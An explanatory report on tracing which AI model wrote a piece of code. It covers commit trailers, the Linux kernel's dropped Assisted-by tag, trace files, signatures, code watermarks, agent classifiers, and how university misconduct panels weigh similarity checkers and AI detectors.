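Commit trailers can record the model automatically, so developers don't have to remember to do it. By default, Claude Code ends a commit message with a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5", which names a version. The line names only the model that made the commit, so it may leave out other models that contributed to the code. The clinic's student, for example, used one model to plan and another to write. Anthropic's *settings reference* also describes an optional advisor, a second model that Claude Code can consult.

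Most signatures are less specific. Cursor's trailer gives only the name "Cursor", and an account such as Devin's bot identifies Devin but not the model it was running. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* therefore sorts pull requests by product and makes no claim about the underlying models. The number of pull requests attributed to agents also depends heavily on what is accepted as a signature. A first search found 4.56 million that seemed to come from agents, but the researchers set aside 38% of them, nearly always because the only clue was the branch name, which users can choose.

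Users can also control the trailers. Horikawa and colleagues report that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor lets both users and administrators switch its trailer off. When a Cursor user complained in a forum thread called *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, the first reply explained where to find the switch. In OpenAI's command-line agent, Codex CLI, the attribution is a line of free text in a configuration file. According to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026), a team can set a standard text, but in March 2026 administrators could not stop individual engineers from overriding it.

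A trailer may be missing even though nobody chose to hide anything. *VS Code changes default for Copilot co-author attribution in commit messages*, by dmitrivMS, gives Microsoft's account of one such case. Version 1.110 of the code editor Visual Studio Code introduced a setting that credits Copilot as a co-author. It could be off, apply to code from Copilot's chat and agent features, or apply to all AI-generated code. It was off by default until version 1.117, which reached users on 22 April. Horikawa and colleagues count changes to this default in three consecutive releases. Trends in Copilot trailers over those months therefore partly reflect Microsoft's choice of default, and a project may have few Copilot trailers just because its developers update their editors late.

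The recorded name can be wrong as well as missing. Git, the system that stores the history of most software projects, accepts any author name a user types. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) uses this to make the record more truthful by setting the author of an agent's commits to "Claude Code". Someone could also use it to blame Claude for code they wrote themselves. Few programmers have a reason to do that, so an engineer can usually believe a trailer that is there, but a missing trailer is much weaker evidence that no AI was involved.

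### The Linux kernel's experiment

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, briefly had almost exactly the record that supporters of model attribution want. In the version for Linux 7.0, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* told contributors who used AI to add this line to their commits:

Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]

The optional tools at the end were analysis programs, such as static checkers. The example in the guidance was "Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Anyone who followed the rule would have recorded the agent, the model version and the checks in one line that stayed with the commit.

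The model's name was the first part of the tag to be removed. On 1 July 2026 a kernel developer, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave companies free advertising and gave everyone else "little or no useful information". In another message that day, Brauner asked how the detail helped the kernel's developers, and suggested that "LLM" alone would still alert reviewers who wanted to take extra care. In a reply, Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes another developer, Theodore Ts'o, whose practical objection to naming models was that some contributors use unreleased ones whose names aren't public.

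Nobody in these messages described a case where knowing the version had helped to find a bug. Hildenbrand (2026), replying on the kernel's mailing list, complained instead that reviewers can't tell whether a contributor used an LLM when the tag is missing, or how the contributor used it when the tag is present. The developer Konstantin Ryabitsev addressed the second complaint with a tag that reads "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This may well be more useful to a reviewer than a version number, since a model that wrote only the tests can't have put a flaw in the code they test.

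The Linux kernel's documentation maintainer, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, noted that at least one maintainer was also removing the tags before applying patches. A later draft of the kernel documentation adopted Brauner's short form.

By October, many contributors weren't using even the short form. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 commits examined for Linux 7.3 had the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. Kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the requirement, but fellow developer Laurent Pinchart replied that clear expectations are worth having even if some people ignore them. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code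 Reviews*, describes the maintainers as having already decided to drop it. The current Linux kernel documentation no longer mentions the tag but still makes the human submitter answerable for the code.

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), which quotes the news site LWN, they suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR objects that nobody will be able to tell whether an LLM introduced a defect that turns up later. The objection has some merit, because an investigator could have started with the roughly 1,850 tagged commits. But those commits would have been a poor basis for comparing AI-written code with the rest, because the rest also contained an unknown amount of AI-written code. Searching for code from one model version had already become impossible in July,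 when the tag stopped including the version.

### Trace files and bills of materials

A trailer covers a whole commit, so it can't show that the student rewrote the line with the clinic's flaw, but a line-level trace file could. Agent Trace, an open format that Cursor published early in 2026, links ranges of lines to the conversation that produced them. It can also record the model's identifier and whether a person, an AI or both wrote the lines.

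Such a file stays accurate only if tools keep it up to date. If the student adds ten lines at the top of the program in an ordinary text editor, every recorded line range below them is off by ten. If the file also stores a hash of the lines, a short code calculated from their exact text, a tool can find them again after they move. The hash also shows whether the lines have changed, but not who changed them. The file is ordinary text, so anyone who can change the repository can change the record. When someone copies the function to another project, the entry does not go with it unless their tools copy it too.

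A software bill of materials lists the parts that make up a program. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now list AI models and the data behind them, but these entries are for models that the product itself runs. If the clinic's site had a chatbot, its bill of materials should name the chatbot's model. The site has no chatbot, so a complete and accurate bill could list its web framework and database library without mentioning Sonnet 4.5. A company could add a note naming the model that wrote the code, but it would have to get the name from one of the other records.

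### Signatures and logs

A digital signature makes it hard to alter a record without detection. The signer's software calculates a hash of the record and combines it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If someone later changes "Sonnet 4.5" to "Opus 5.5", the check fails.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. A student who used a model can still sign a commit that says a human wrote everything, and the signature will be valid. A signature from the company that ran the model would be much better evidence, because the company knows which model it ran and the student doesn't have its key.

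However, a signature that covers exact text stops matching as soon as the text changes. Squashing has the same effect, because it creates a new commit that the old signature doesn't cover. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents store attribution in a form that survives edits and squashing, such as signed commit metadata. To do this, the repository would have to keep the original signed output alongside the final code, so that an engineer could compare them. In the clinic's case, the comparison would show that Sonnet 4.5 had written a different database command from the one in use.

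The model's provider has the strongest record for as long as it keeps its logs, because it has to choose a version to run the request and the customer can't edit the logs. But the logs show only what the model returned, so someone has to match that output to the developer's code, which is difficult if the developer edited it heavily. Logs of prompts and code can also contain trade secrets or patients' details, which gives providers a good reason to delete them. The engineer would need to ask the right company. Amazon ran the student's model, so Anthropic may have no record of the request. If the student had run an open-weight model on a laptop, there would be no provider to ask.

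### Watermarks in the code itself

All of these records are separate from the code, so they don't carry over when someone pastes a function into another project. A watermark is embedded in the code itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced the best-known method, which slightly changes how the model chooses each token.

Before each choice, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part. To a reader without the key, the division looks random. The program then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the scores of all the green tokens, which makes the model more likely to pick one. If the green tokens had a total probability of *p* before, they now have

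p′ = p·exp(δ) / (p·exp(δ) + 1 − p)

To look for the watermark, a detector with the key works out which tokens were green and counts them. If half of the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary code should have about *T*/2 green tokens out of *T*. The detector measures how far the actual number, *G*, is above that:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Code without the watermark would score above 4 only about once in 30,000 samples. A company that gave each model version its own key could tell which version had written the code.

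The method works only where the model has more than one plausible next token, and in code it often has just one. With δ set to 2, the chance of a green token rises from 50% to 88% where green and red tokens are equally likely, as they might be when the model names a variable. But sometimes one token has a probability of 99%, such as the colon at the end of a Python "if" line. If that token is green, the bias changes almost nothing. If it is red, the chance of a green token rises from 1% to only 7%. The average over these two cases is 53.4%, barely above the 50% of unmarked code.

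To expect a *z* of 4, the detector needs about 28 tokens of the first kind but about 3,450 of the second, far more than the clinic's function contains. A larger δ would strengthen the mark, but it would also make the model choose unlikely tokens more often. An odd word does little harm in an essay, but one wrong token can stop a program from working. In *Who Wrote this Code?* (2024), Lee and colleagues proposed marking and counting only the tokens where the model is uncertain. This protects the code but leaves fewer tokens to carry the mark.

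Rewriting code removes the watermark token by token. Because the division into green and red depends on the previous token, renaming a variable can change whether the name and the token after it count as green. If a rewrite replaces half of the tokens, only about half of the new ones will be green, and a *z* of 6 falls to about 3. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) tested watermarked code after an ordinary obfuscator had rewritten it, and detectors for three watermarking methods did about as well as chance. A developer who isn't trying to hide anything won't usually run an obfuscator, so a watermark might still survive in a large body of lightly edited code. It is least useful against someone who wants to remove it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the watermark out.

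### Telling known agents apart

If there is no record, an engineer can still look at how the contributor described the change. Ghaleb's first study suggested that this works very well. Its classifier used 41 features of commit messages, pull requests and code to tell five coding agents apart in 33,580 pull requests, with an F1 of 97.2%.

That figure is an average weighted by each agent's number of pull requests. OpenAI Codex, with nearly two thirds of them, had an F1 of 99%. Claude Code had 458 pull requests and an F1 of 67%. The classifier identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and attributed 137 of them to Devin. The unweighted average, or macro F1, is 89%. Every pull request in the test came from one of the five agents, so the test did not measure whether the classifier can distinguish their work from a human's.

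Some of the apparent differences in style came from disclosure text. The most important feature was the share of commit messages that run over more than one line, and a trailer adds lines. In the later study, *AgenTag*, Ghaleb removed trailers, links to the tools, standard templates and the agents' names before measuring anything. The share of multi-line messages fell from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot. The first study had described long, multi-line messages as characteristic of Codex, but *AgenTag* found that Codex writes unusually short ones. The earlier classifier had apparently identified Codex by the lack of extra lines, and a measure of a feature's importance doesn't show whether high or low values of that feature identify an agent.

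Most agents remained easy to recognise without their signatures. Weighted F1 was 0.947 on the text alone, compared with 0.973 when Ghaleb left everything in. Copilot, for example, opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". But Claude Code's F1 fell from 0.717 to 0.446, and even that may overstate how well the method works. The dataset includes Claude Code's pull requests only if they carried its trailer, so it has no examples from people who had switched the trailer off, the people an investigator would most want to catch.

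*AgenTag* can also detect that a pull request came from an agent it wasn't trained on, which most of the classifiers for code snippets can't do. It converts each pull request into a list of numbers and learns to place pull requests by the same agent close together. A pull request that is far from the centre of every known agent's group probably came from a new agent. To test this, Ghaleb trained the system on four agents and tested it with the fifth, leaving out each agent in turn. He measured AUC, which here is the chance that a random pull request from a known agent lands closer to a centre than one from the new agent does. The average over the five agents was 0.837, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1.

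Ten labelled pull requests were enough to add the new agent to the list, but macro F1 over the five agents was then 0.674, compared with 0.840 when the system had trained on all five. Ghaleb recommends using the "unknown agent" result to decide which pull requests to examine more closely, not as proof of who wrote them.

### Finding agents among humans

The clinic's engineer has a more basic problem because most commits in most projects still come from people, and the engineer doesn't know which ones came from agents. In October 2026, Horikawa and colleagues tested whether a detector could identify agents' commits once the signatures were gone.

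The researchers collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 long-running projects on GitHub. About 5 million dated from before coding agents existed and showed how human habits had changed. From June 2025 to August 2026, about 170,000 commits had the signature of Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Google Jules. Another 2.65 million had no sign of AI, though some of these surely had undisclosed AI help. The researchers then deleted the signatures, trained several detectors, and tested them on projects that the detectors hadn't seen. In the main test, agents had made 5.9% of the commits.

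The best detector counted words and other fragments in the commit message and the changed code, a method called TF-IDF. Its AUC was 0.859, so given one commit by an agent and one by a human, it would rank the agent's higher about 86% of the time. But its precision was only 0.332, which means that about two out of three commits it flagged were in the human group, and it missed half of the agents' commits. Flagging only the top 1% of another detector's ranking raised its precision from 0.184 at the normal threshold to only 0.316, and that 1% contained only about 5% of the agents' commits.

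As with pull requests, the clues were mostly in the writing. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words in a project where the typical human message had 10. When TF-IDF was given only the code, its AUC fell to 0.716. The other detector, an XGBoost classifier with 32 features, scored 0.792, and a version given only the message's word count and the number of changed lines and files scored 0.789. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a much more capable model, did about as well as XGBoost, scoring 0.802 on a smaller sample after being given 16 examples.

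The researchers then compared each agent's commits with human ones from the same project, language and month, with messages and changes of similar size. XGBoost's AUC for Claude Code dropped from 0.786 to 0.543, close to guessing. Its AUC for Copilot stayed higher, at 0.692. The matched test is too strict in one way, because Claude Code does tend to write long messages and that is a legitimate clue for a detector. But a user can remove that clue by asking for short messages, and the matched result shows how poorly the detector would then perform.

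### Why both sets of results can be right

The F1 of 97.2% and the precision of 33.2% are compatible because they measure performance on different tasks. In the first study, every pull request was known to come from one of five agents, and the task was to identify which one. This is fairly easy because agents have fixed templates and habits, and there were only five sets to tell apart. Telling agents from human contributors is harder because humans have thousands of different habits, and some of them also write long, tidy messages.

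*AgenTag* did ask whether a pull request came from an agent or a human, and scored 0.89. But half of the pull requests in that test came from agents. Suppose a detector recognises 89% of agents' commits and wrongly flags 11% of human ones, which would give it an F1 of 0.89 on balanced data. In 1,000 commits of which 59 are by agents,

correct flags = 0.89 × 59 = 52.5

false flags = 0.11 × 941 = 103.5

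precision = 52.5 / (52.5 + 103.5) = 0.34

So a detector that looks excellent in a balanced test would have almost the same low precision as the best one in the October study. Their likelihood ratios are also close. The imaginary detector's ratio is 0.89 / 0.11, or 8.1. TF-IDF found 49.7% of the agents' commits, and its precision implies that it flagged 6.3% of the human ones, so its ratio is 7.9. A ratio of about 8 raises a probability of 50% to 89%, but it raises a base rate of 5.9% to only 33%.

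The base rate is only part of the explanation, because TF-IDF caught half of the agents' commits, while the imaginary detector catches nearly nine tenths. Commits also give a detector less information than pull requests, which have a title and a description. In *AgenTag*, a detector using only that text reached an F1 of 0.85. Projects differ too, and when Ghaleb tested the text-only detector on projects it hadn't trained on, its F1 was 0.81.

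The two studies also tested unseen agents differently. *AgenTag* compared a new agent's pull requests with those of agents it knew, and did not have to distinguish them from human ones. Horikawa and colleagues trained on four agents and then looked for the fifth among human commits. For Claude Code, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.702 and TF-IDF had one of 0.524, so the vocabulary that identified other agents was little help in identifying this one. At the threshold that had worked best for the known agents, XGBoost found 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. If all of an organisation's developers switched to a new agent, an organisation that relied on such a detector could wrongly conclude that it had almost no new AI-written code.

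Known agents change too. A detector trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot the next month, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 that August, without retraining. Over part of that time, fewer of Copilot's messages contained the "Initial plan" line, perhaps because projects changed how they merged its work. Human messages have also been getting longer, which brings them closer to the agents'.

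If the share of AI-written code rose, a detector's flags would become more reliable even if the detector didn't improve. One unchanged detector's precision for Claude Code rose from 0.028 to 0.320 as Claude Code's share of the tested commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. In a team where agents make half of the commits, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 8 would usually be right. But the flag wouldn't identify the model version, which is needed to recall code or to use a table of a model's typical flaws.

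If a project needs to know which commits came from agents, Horikawa and colleagues advise it to require disclosure and enforce this in continuous integration, the automatic checks that run before code is merged. These checks can reject a commit that has no trailer, but they can't verify that the name in the trailer is correct.

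## Model identity in plagiarism and misconduct disputes

Universities, like software projects, can require people to name any AI tool they used, and both have trouble checking the answer. If a lecturer doubts a student's answer, the case may go to a misconduct panel. The panel must decide whether the student broke the rule that applied to the work, so the model's identity matters only if the rule or the student's defence depends on it.

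### What a panel has to decide

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, gives guidance on such cases in its *Casework note* on AI and misconduct. The university has to prove on the balance of probability (that is, more likely than not) that misconduct took place, and the student doesn't have to disprove it. The university should tell the student in writing which rule they may have broken and why it thinks so, share all its evidence, including any detector report, and consider whether it suspects the whole submission or only part.

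If the clinic student's course banned all AI help, the verdict would be the same whether the student used Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 5.5. The panel would only have to decide whether the student used AI, which is easier than identifying the model.

A model's name can still be evidence that a student used AI. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection system for a C programming course at Purdue University. Among other signs, the system looks for comments that name a model, which students sometimes paste in by accident. Such a comment is equally strong evidence whichever model it names.

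### When the name could matter

Suppose the course allows only an assistant that the university provides, and the lecturer thinks the student used something else. Identifying the model may not settle this, because the approved assistant may run on a commercial model that anyone can use through a public chatbot. The university's records are better evidence, because they should contain the conversation if the approved assistant wrote the function.

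If a student declared using Copilot and a classifier attributes the code to Claude, the two don't conflict, since Copilot can run Claude models. The attribution would contradict the declaration only if the declared tool couldn't have used that model. Often the disagreement is about how much the tool did. A student who declared that ChatGPT fixed a few bugs may have let it write all the code, and identifying the model wouldn't show which happened.

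The model's identity matters most when two students submit near-identical programs and each says they asked the same model and never saw the other's work. A lecturer can test this claim by giving the model the same assignment many times. The explanation helps the students only if the course allowed AI. If it didn't, they have admitted to using AI without permission.

### What a similarity checker measures

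Lecturers usually find such pairs with a similarity checker. The best known is MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity), developed at Stanford University. As *PasteTrace* (2025) explains, MOSS cuts each program into short fragments of a fixed length, hashes each one, and compares a selection of the hashes with those from other programs. Another checker, JPlag, converts each program into a sequence of tokens without variable or function names, then looks for long stretches that two programs share. Renaming every variable therefore doesn't hide copying from either tool.

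A plagiarism checker compares every pair of programs, which means 1,225 pairs for a class of 50, and lists the most similar pairs first. No similarity score proves copying. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025) points out that typical scores differ between assignments, so no single threshold suits them all, and a person has to inspect the pairs and decide.

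The method works well when a student's code came from another person. In a disciplinary case at the University of Toronto, MOSS flagged a student's 2022 assignment for an introductory course as highly similar to other students' work, and the tribunal decided the case on facts that both sides had agreed on. In another case there, a student had paid someone $300 to write a 2024 project, and the writer had copied much of it from a project a former student had posted online. The instructor ran MOSS and then reviewed the code personally.

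Code from a model has no original to compare it with. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) gives this as a reason to doubt that detection will deter cheating with AI. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) adds that a similarity checker will treat a model's answer as the student's own work, because it matches nothing else in the class. However, two students' answers may match if both asked the same model.

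### How alike one model's answers are

Sağlam and Schmid had GPT-4 write 50 solutions to each of three Java assignments and compared them using JPlag. The table gives the median similarity between programs by different students and between programs by GPT-4, followed by the 75th percentile for the GPT-4 pairs.

| Assignment | Two students | Two GPT-4 programs | Top quarter of GPT-4 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
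| Searching a social network | 5% | 20% | above 33% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 0% | 33% | above 52% |
| Tic-tac-toe game | 6% | 21% | above 32% |

GPT-4's programs were clearly more alike than the students' were, but a typical pair was far from identical. Programs from an older model, GPT-J, varied even more. *Fooling MOSS Detection with Pretrained Language Models* (2022) found that GPT-J's correct solutions differed widely from one another and that none stood out as likely plagiarism.

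Some newer models produce answers that are much more alike. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 answers per exercise from three small open-weight models. Some exercises were short Python tasks, such as writing a function that finds the largest value in a list of mixed types. After training that rewarded only correct answers, two answers by the same Qwen3 model to one of these short exercises had an average JPlag similarity of about 70%, compared with about 45% for Olmo3-7B. On two sets of harder problems, the three models' averages ranged from 54% to 66%.

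These figures depend heavily on training and settings. When the researchers also rewarded Qwen3-4B for giving varied answers, its average on the short exercises fell to 18%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2, which makes the choice of tokens more random, lowered the ordinary version's average from 70% to 58%. A panel therefore can't apply a similarity figure from a published study of one model to another model, or even to another version of the same model.

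Students' habits and the assignment also affect how similar submissions are. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) studied an assignment in which students could use AI. More than 80% of the students reused the model's code with little or no change. The submissions were highly similar, partly because the course had given everyone the same skeleton to fill in.

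### Testing the same-model explanation

The lecturer should first ask each student separately which product and version they used, when they used it and what they typed, and request the saved conversations. If both students can produce conversations that contain their submitted code, the lecturer may not need to sample the model.

Otherwise, the lecturer can generate 50 answers with that version, each in a new conversation, using prompts like those the students describe. The lecturer then removes the skeleton code that the course supplied, runs the checker on every pair of answers, and counts how many pairs are at least as similar as the two students' programs. *Same Same But Different* (2025) suggests adding AI-generated programs to the submissions in a plagiarism check. Adding them would also show whether either student's program looks like the model's work.

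Suppose the two students' programs are 85% similar, and 49 of the model's 1,225 pairs (4%) are at least that similar. The lecturer estimates from past cases that 60% of programs copied from a classmate stay that similar after the copier has edited them. The match is then 0.60 / 0.04 = 15 times as probable if one student copied as it is if both asked the model independently. But if 490 of the model's pairs (40%) are that similar, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5 and the match says almost nothing about copying. A short exercise is more likely to give the second result. (Both percentages are rough, because the 1,225 pairs come from only 50 programs.)

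Even a ratio of 15 can mislead if the lecturer noticed the pair because it was at the top of the checker's list. Suppose 40 students in the class used this model. They form 780 pairs, and in two of those pairs one student really did copy. The lecturer should expect

copied pairs at least 85% similar = 0.60 × 2 = 1.2

independent pairs at least 85% similar = 0.04 × 778 = 31.1

so only about one in 27 of the pairs that look this suspicious would involve copying. The match would be much more incriminating if the lecturer already had a reason to suspect these two students, for example because they had sat together and submitted within a minute of each other.

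Results from the Purdue course suggest that chance matches may be rare on some assignments. In spring 2026, staff concluded that 267 of 584 students had used AI on at least one assignment, but MOSS flagged only two or three suspicious pairs per assignment. The students may have used different models or edited the output. Even so, two students in the course who submitted near-identical programs would find it harder to blame the similarity on a shared model.

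Sampling can't show that both students used the same model, because different models often choose the same solution. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had 24 models answer 1,000 contest problems 50 times each, then scored the solutions with an estimate of how many different algorithms they contained. Human solutions scored 14.27, the most varied model scored 4.84, and the pooled answers of all 24 models scored only 6.69. The models also tended to choose the approach more popular among people, so two students using different models, or one using a model and one using a textbook, could end up with much the same program.

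Sampling also cannot distinguish two students who both asked the model from one who asked it and sent the answer to the other, because both programs would look like the model's work in either case. Lecturers have often relied on shared mistakes to prove copying, but these are weaker evidence when models are involved. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared which tests different solutions passed and failed. It found that models' solutions failed in very similar ways, especially when they came from the same model, while human solutions varied more in how they failed.

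Shared details that the model doesn't produce are more useful. The clinic's student rewrote the database command by hand. If a classmate's program contained the same rewritten command, and none of 50 samples from Sonnet 4.5 did, the students' use of the same model would not explain the match.

### What a flag from a detector means

Most accusations involve a single student, so the lecturer has no matching program from another student and may turn to a detector that is said to recognise AI-written code. How likely it is that a flagged student used AI without declaring it depends on both the detector and how many students in the class did so. In an example with invented numbers, 30% of a class of 200 students used AI without declaring it. The detector flags 80% of those students and 5% of the others.

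| | Undeclared AI use | No undeclared AI use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Flagged | 48 | 7 | 55 |

The probability that a flagged student used AI is 48 / 55, or 87%. The rule for combining odds gives the same answer:

prior odds = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

likelihood ratio = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

posterior odds = 0.43 × 16 = 6.9, which is a probability of 87%

If only 10% of the class had used AI, the detector would flag 16 of the 20 users and nine of the other 180 students. The probability that a flagged student had used AI would then be 16 / 25, or 64%, even though the detector and the student's code had not changed. The lecturer rarely knows what share of the class used AI, because students do not always declare it.

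Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. The Purdue course has 13 assignments. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest submissions and its errors were independent, an honest student would have a 49% chance of being flagged at least once during the course (1 − 0.95¹³). With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance would be 12%. The errors would probably not be independent, however, because a student with an unusual style would keep setting off the detector. Several flags against the same student are therefore weaker evidence than they appear to be.

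### Why 95% accuracy isn't a 95% probability

A lecturer who wants to know which model a student used might try a classifier like the one by Bisztray and colleagues, which was 95.4% accurate at telling five models apart. The test included only programs written by those five models, with the same number from each. In a class, some programs come from other sources, and students use some models more than others.

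Suppose that of the 60 students in the example who used AI, 40 used model A and five used each of models B, C, D and E. The classifier correctly identifies 95% of each model's programs and divides its errors evenly, so each wrong model gets 1.25%. It has no option for human-written code, so assume that it divides the 140 honest students' programs evenly among the five models. If the lecturer runs it on the whole class, the programs labelled "model B" will be

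written by model B: 0.95 × 5 = 4.75

written by another model: 0.0125 × 55 = 0.69

written by a student: 0.20 × 140 = 28

probability that B wrote the program = 4.75 / 33.44 = 14%

The lecturer could run the classifier only on the 55 programs that the detector had flagged. If the detector works equally well on every model, four of these are by model B, 44 by other models and seven by honest students. The same calculation then gives 3.8 / 5.75, or 66%. This is much better, but a panel that took "95% accurate" at face value would still think the chance of error was 5% when it was 34%.

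In a real class, the programs labelled "model B" may also include some written by models that aren't on the list. Even a correct label shows only that model B wrote the code, not how the student got it. The student might have copied it from a friend who had used model B.

### Detectors tested on code

The detector in the example is imaginary, and the evidence on real ones is mixed. Racovan and colleagues cite research in which existing detectors were right about half the time on code, and other research in which small changes to AI-written code made it much harder to detect. They also cite a detector that achieved an F1 of 0.98 to 0.99, but researchers trained it for one course whose assignments don't change. It recognised code from particular models, and other universities couldn't easily reuse it.

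Argus, the Purdue system, gives each student a score based partly on style features that the course doesn't teach and partly on how the work developed. The course's server saves a copy of the code every time a student compiles it. Argus raises the score if, for example, at least 30 new lines appear at a rate of 15 or more a minute, which suggests the student pasted them in. To weight the style features, staff had leading models do old assignments. The system ignores a feature if most of the class uses it.

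Three staff members reviewed the students with the highest scores in spring 2026, spending a median of about 90 seconds on each. Among the top 150, they found only four with too little evidence to pursue. Some of the four had pasted text from the assignment description, and others had consistently used advanced features, as someone with earlier programming experience would.

Argus may be wrong about more than four students in 150, because nobody knows which students used AI. The reviewers looked at the same features that had raised the scores, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Better evidence comes from earlier years. The average score was 1.1 in 2020 and 0.5 in 2022, before AI assistants were in wide use, and 11.9 in 2026. Students whom staff flagged in 2026 also did worse in supervised exams, averaging 61.9% compared with 73.5% for the rest. These results suggest that the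 scores reflect AI use across the class, but they are much weaker evidence about any one student, because many honest students do badly in exams.

AI-written code is harder to detect in files that also contain human-written code. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector for files in which AI wrote anything from a few lines to the whole program, and tested it on code from public repositories. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written files, it detected an average of 48% of the files involving AI. It did best when a model had written the whole file from a description, and worst when the model had filled gaps in a person's code. The false-alarm rate stayed below 1% on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022.

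At these rates, a detector in the invented class would flag 29 of the 60 AI users and one or two of the 140 honest students, so about 95% of its flags would be correct. It would miss the other 31 AI users, many of whom would have mixed the model's code with their own, as the clinic's student did.

Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar material. In *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026) trained a detector on solutions to algorithm problems in three programming languages. Its F1 was 0.996 on similar code but 0.789 on a test that included new languages and kinds of software. A smaller version fell from 0.991 to 0.450 on the same tests, so a university can't judge a detector by its results on familiar data. The university would have to test it on its own students' assignments, ideally ones submitted before AI assistants existed.

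Short exercises limit every detector, because a careful student and a model may write the same ten lines.

Research on prose shows that trying to catch partial AI use can raise the false-alarm rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested commercial detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before the release of ChatGPT. Two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely labelled these essays as AI-written. But also counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and accepting less confident results raised its false-alarm rate about tenfold.

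### A reason to ask questions

Racovan and colleagues present Argus as a way to choose which students' work to review, and say that a high score is never evidence of misconduct. Their course produced 7,769 submissions and 381,748 saved versions in one semester, far more than staff could read. Without a detector, lecturers would rely on hunches to choose which students to investigate. In *Editrail* (2026), one instructor remarks that AI-written code is often "too beautiful and concise" compared with students' code, but that description would also fit the best students' work. A false alarm does much more harm if it leads to a formal accusation against a student than if it only takes two minutes of a lecturer's time.

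A detector's score is weak as proof, even if the detector is accurate, because a student can hardly respond to a bare statement that the code is "92% AI". They can respond to the claim that 200 lines appeared in one minute, perhaps by showing that they wrote the code in another editor. The OIA tells panels to understand the limits of detection software and weigh its results against other evidence. It also asks them to check whether they suspect a student only because of a writing style that comes from a disability or from working in a second language.

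Several appeals have depended on these points, though the best-documented ones involve prose. In OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a student given zero for an essay objected that the same software had wrongly flagged an earlier essay. The OIA upheld the complaint. According to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*, the student was autistic and the university had not properly considered the student's evidence, including planning notes for the essay. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The two Toronto cases involved code, but the disputed code came from people.

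Universities can win misconduct disputes without a detector. Mondaq's *AI and plagiarism in higher education* describes a case in which the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student because exam answers didn't match the student's earlier style and contained ideas the class hadn't covered. A federal court dismissed the student's lawsuit, finding that the university had given detailed notice of the allegations, a full chance to present evidence and a right of appeal. The ruling was about whether the procedure was fair, so it doesn't show that comparing styles is reliable.

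### Drafts, logs and explanations

A program's development history is usually better evidence than the finished code. For the clinic's student, it might show the whole function appearing at once, followed by an hour of renaming variables and deleting comments. Racovan and colleagues found that a student's score on Argus sometimes dropped sharply just before the deadline, which usually meant the student was removing suspicious code. Drafts can also clear a student by showing an idea develop through false starts. They are not conclusive, since a coding agent can also save its work in small steps. A student who keeps no drafts may just be disorganised.

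A saved conversation with a model shows what the student asked for and how the model replied, which no classifier can recover from the code. It is the best evidence for a student who says that the model only explained an error message. However, the student chooses which conversations to hand over and may omit some. The provider's logs could show the omitted conversations, but a university usually cannot access them unless it supplied the assistant.

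An oral examination, or viva, tests whether the student understands the code. The lecturer could ask why the clinic's site builds its database command by joining pieces of text, or ask the student to change the search to find appointments by date. The answers don't establish who wrote the code, because a student can study a model's code the night before and an honest student can forget their own. The OIA advises panels to consider how long ago the student did the work.

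Panels can also misinterpret the answers. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem describes a student who told a panel they had used Google to find synonyms because English wasn't their first language. The panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase, and the OIA partly upheld the student's complaint. In another of the OIA's *Case Summaries*, a student admitted in a viva to having used AI in a dissertation. The panel had also considered draft notes and the student's written and spoken responses, and the OIA did not uphold the complaint.

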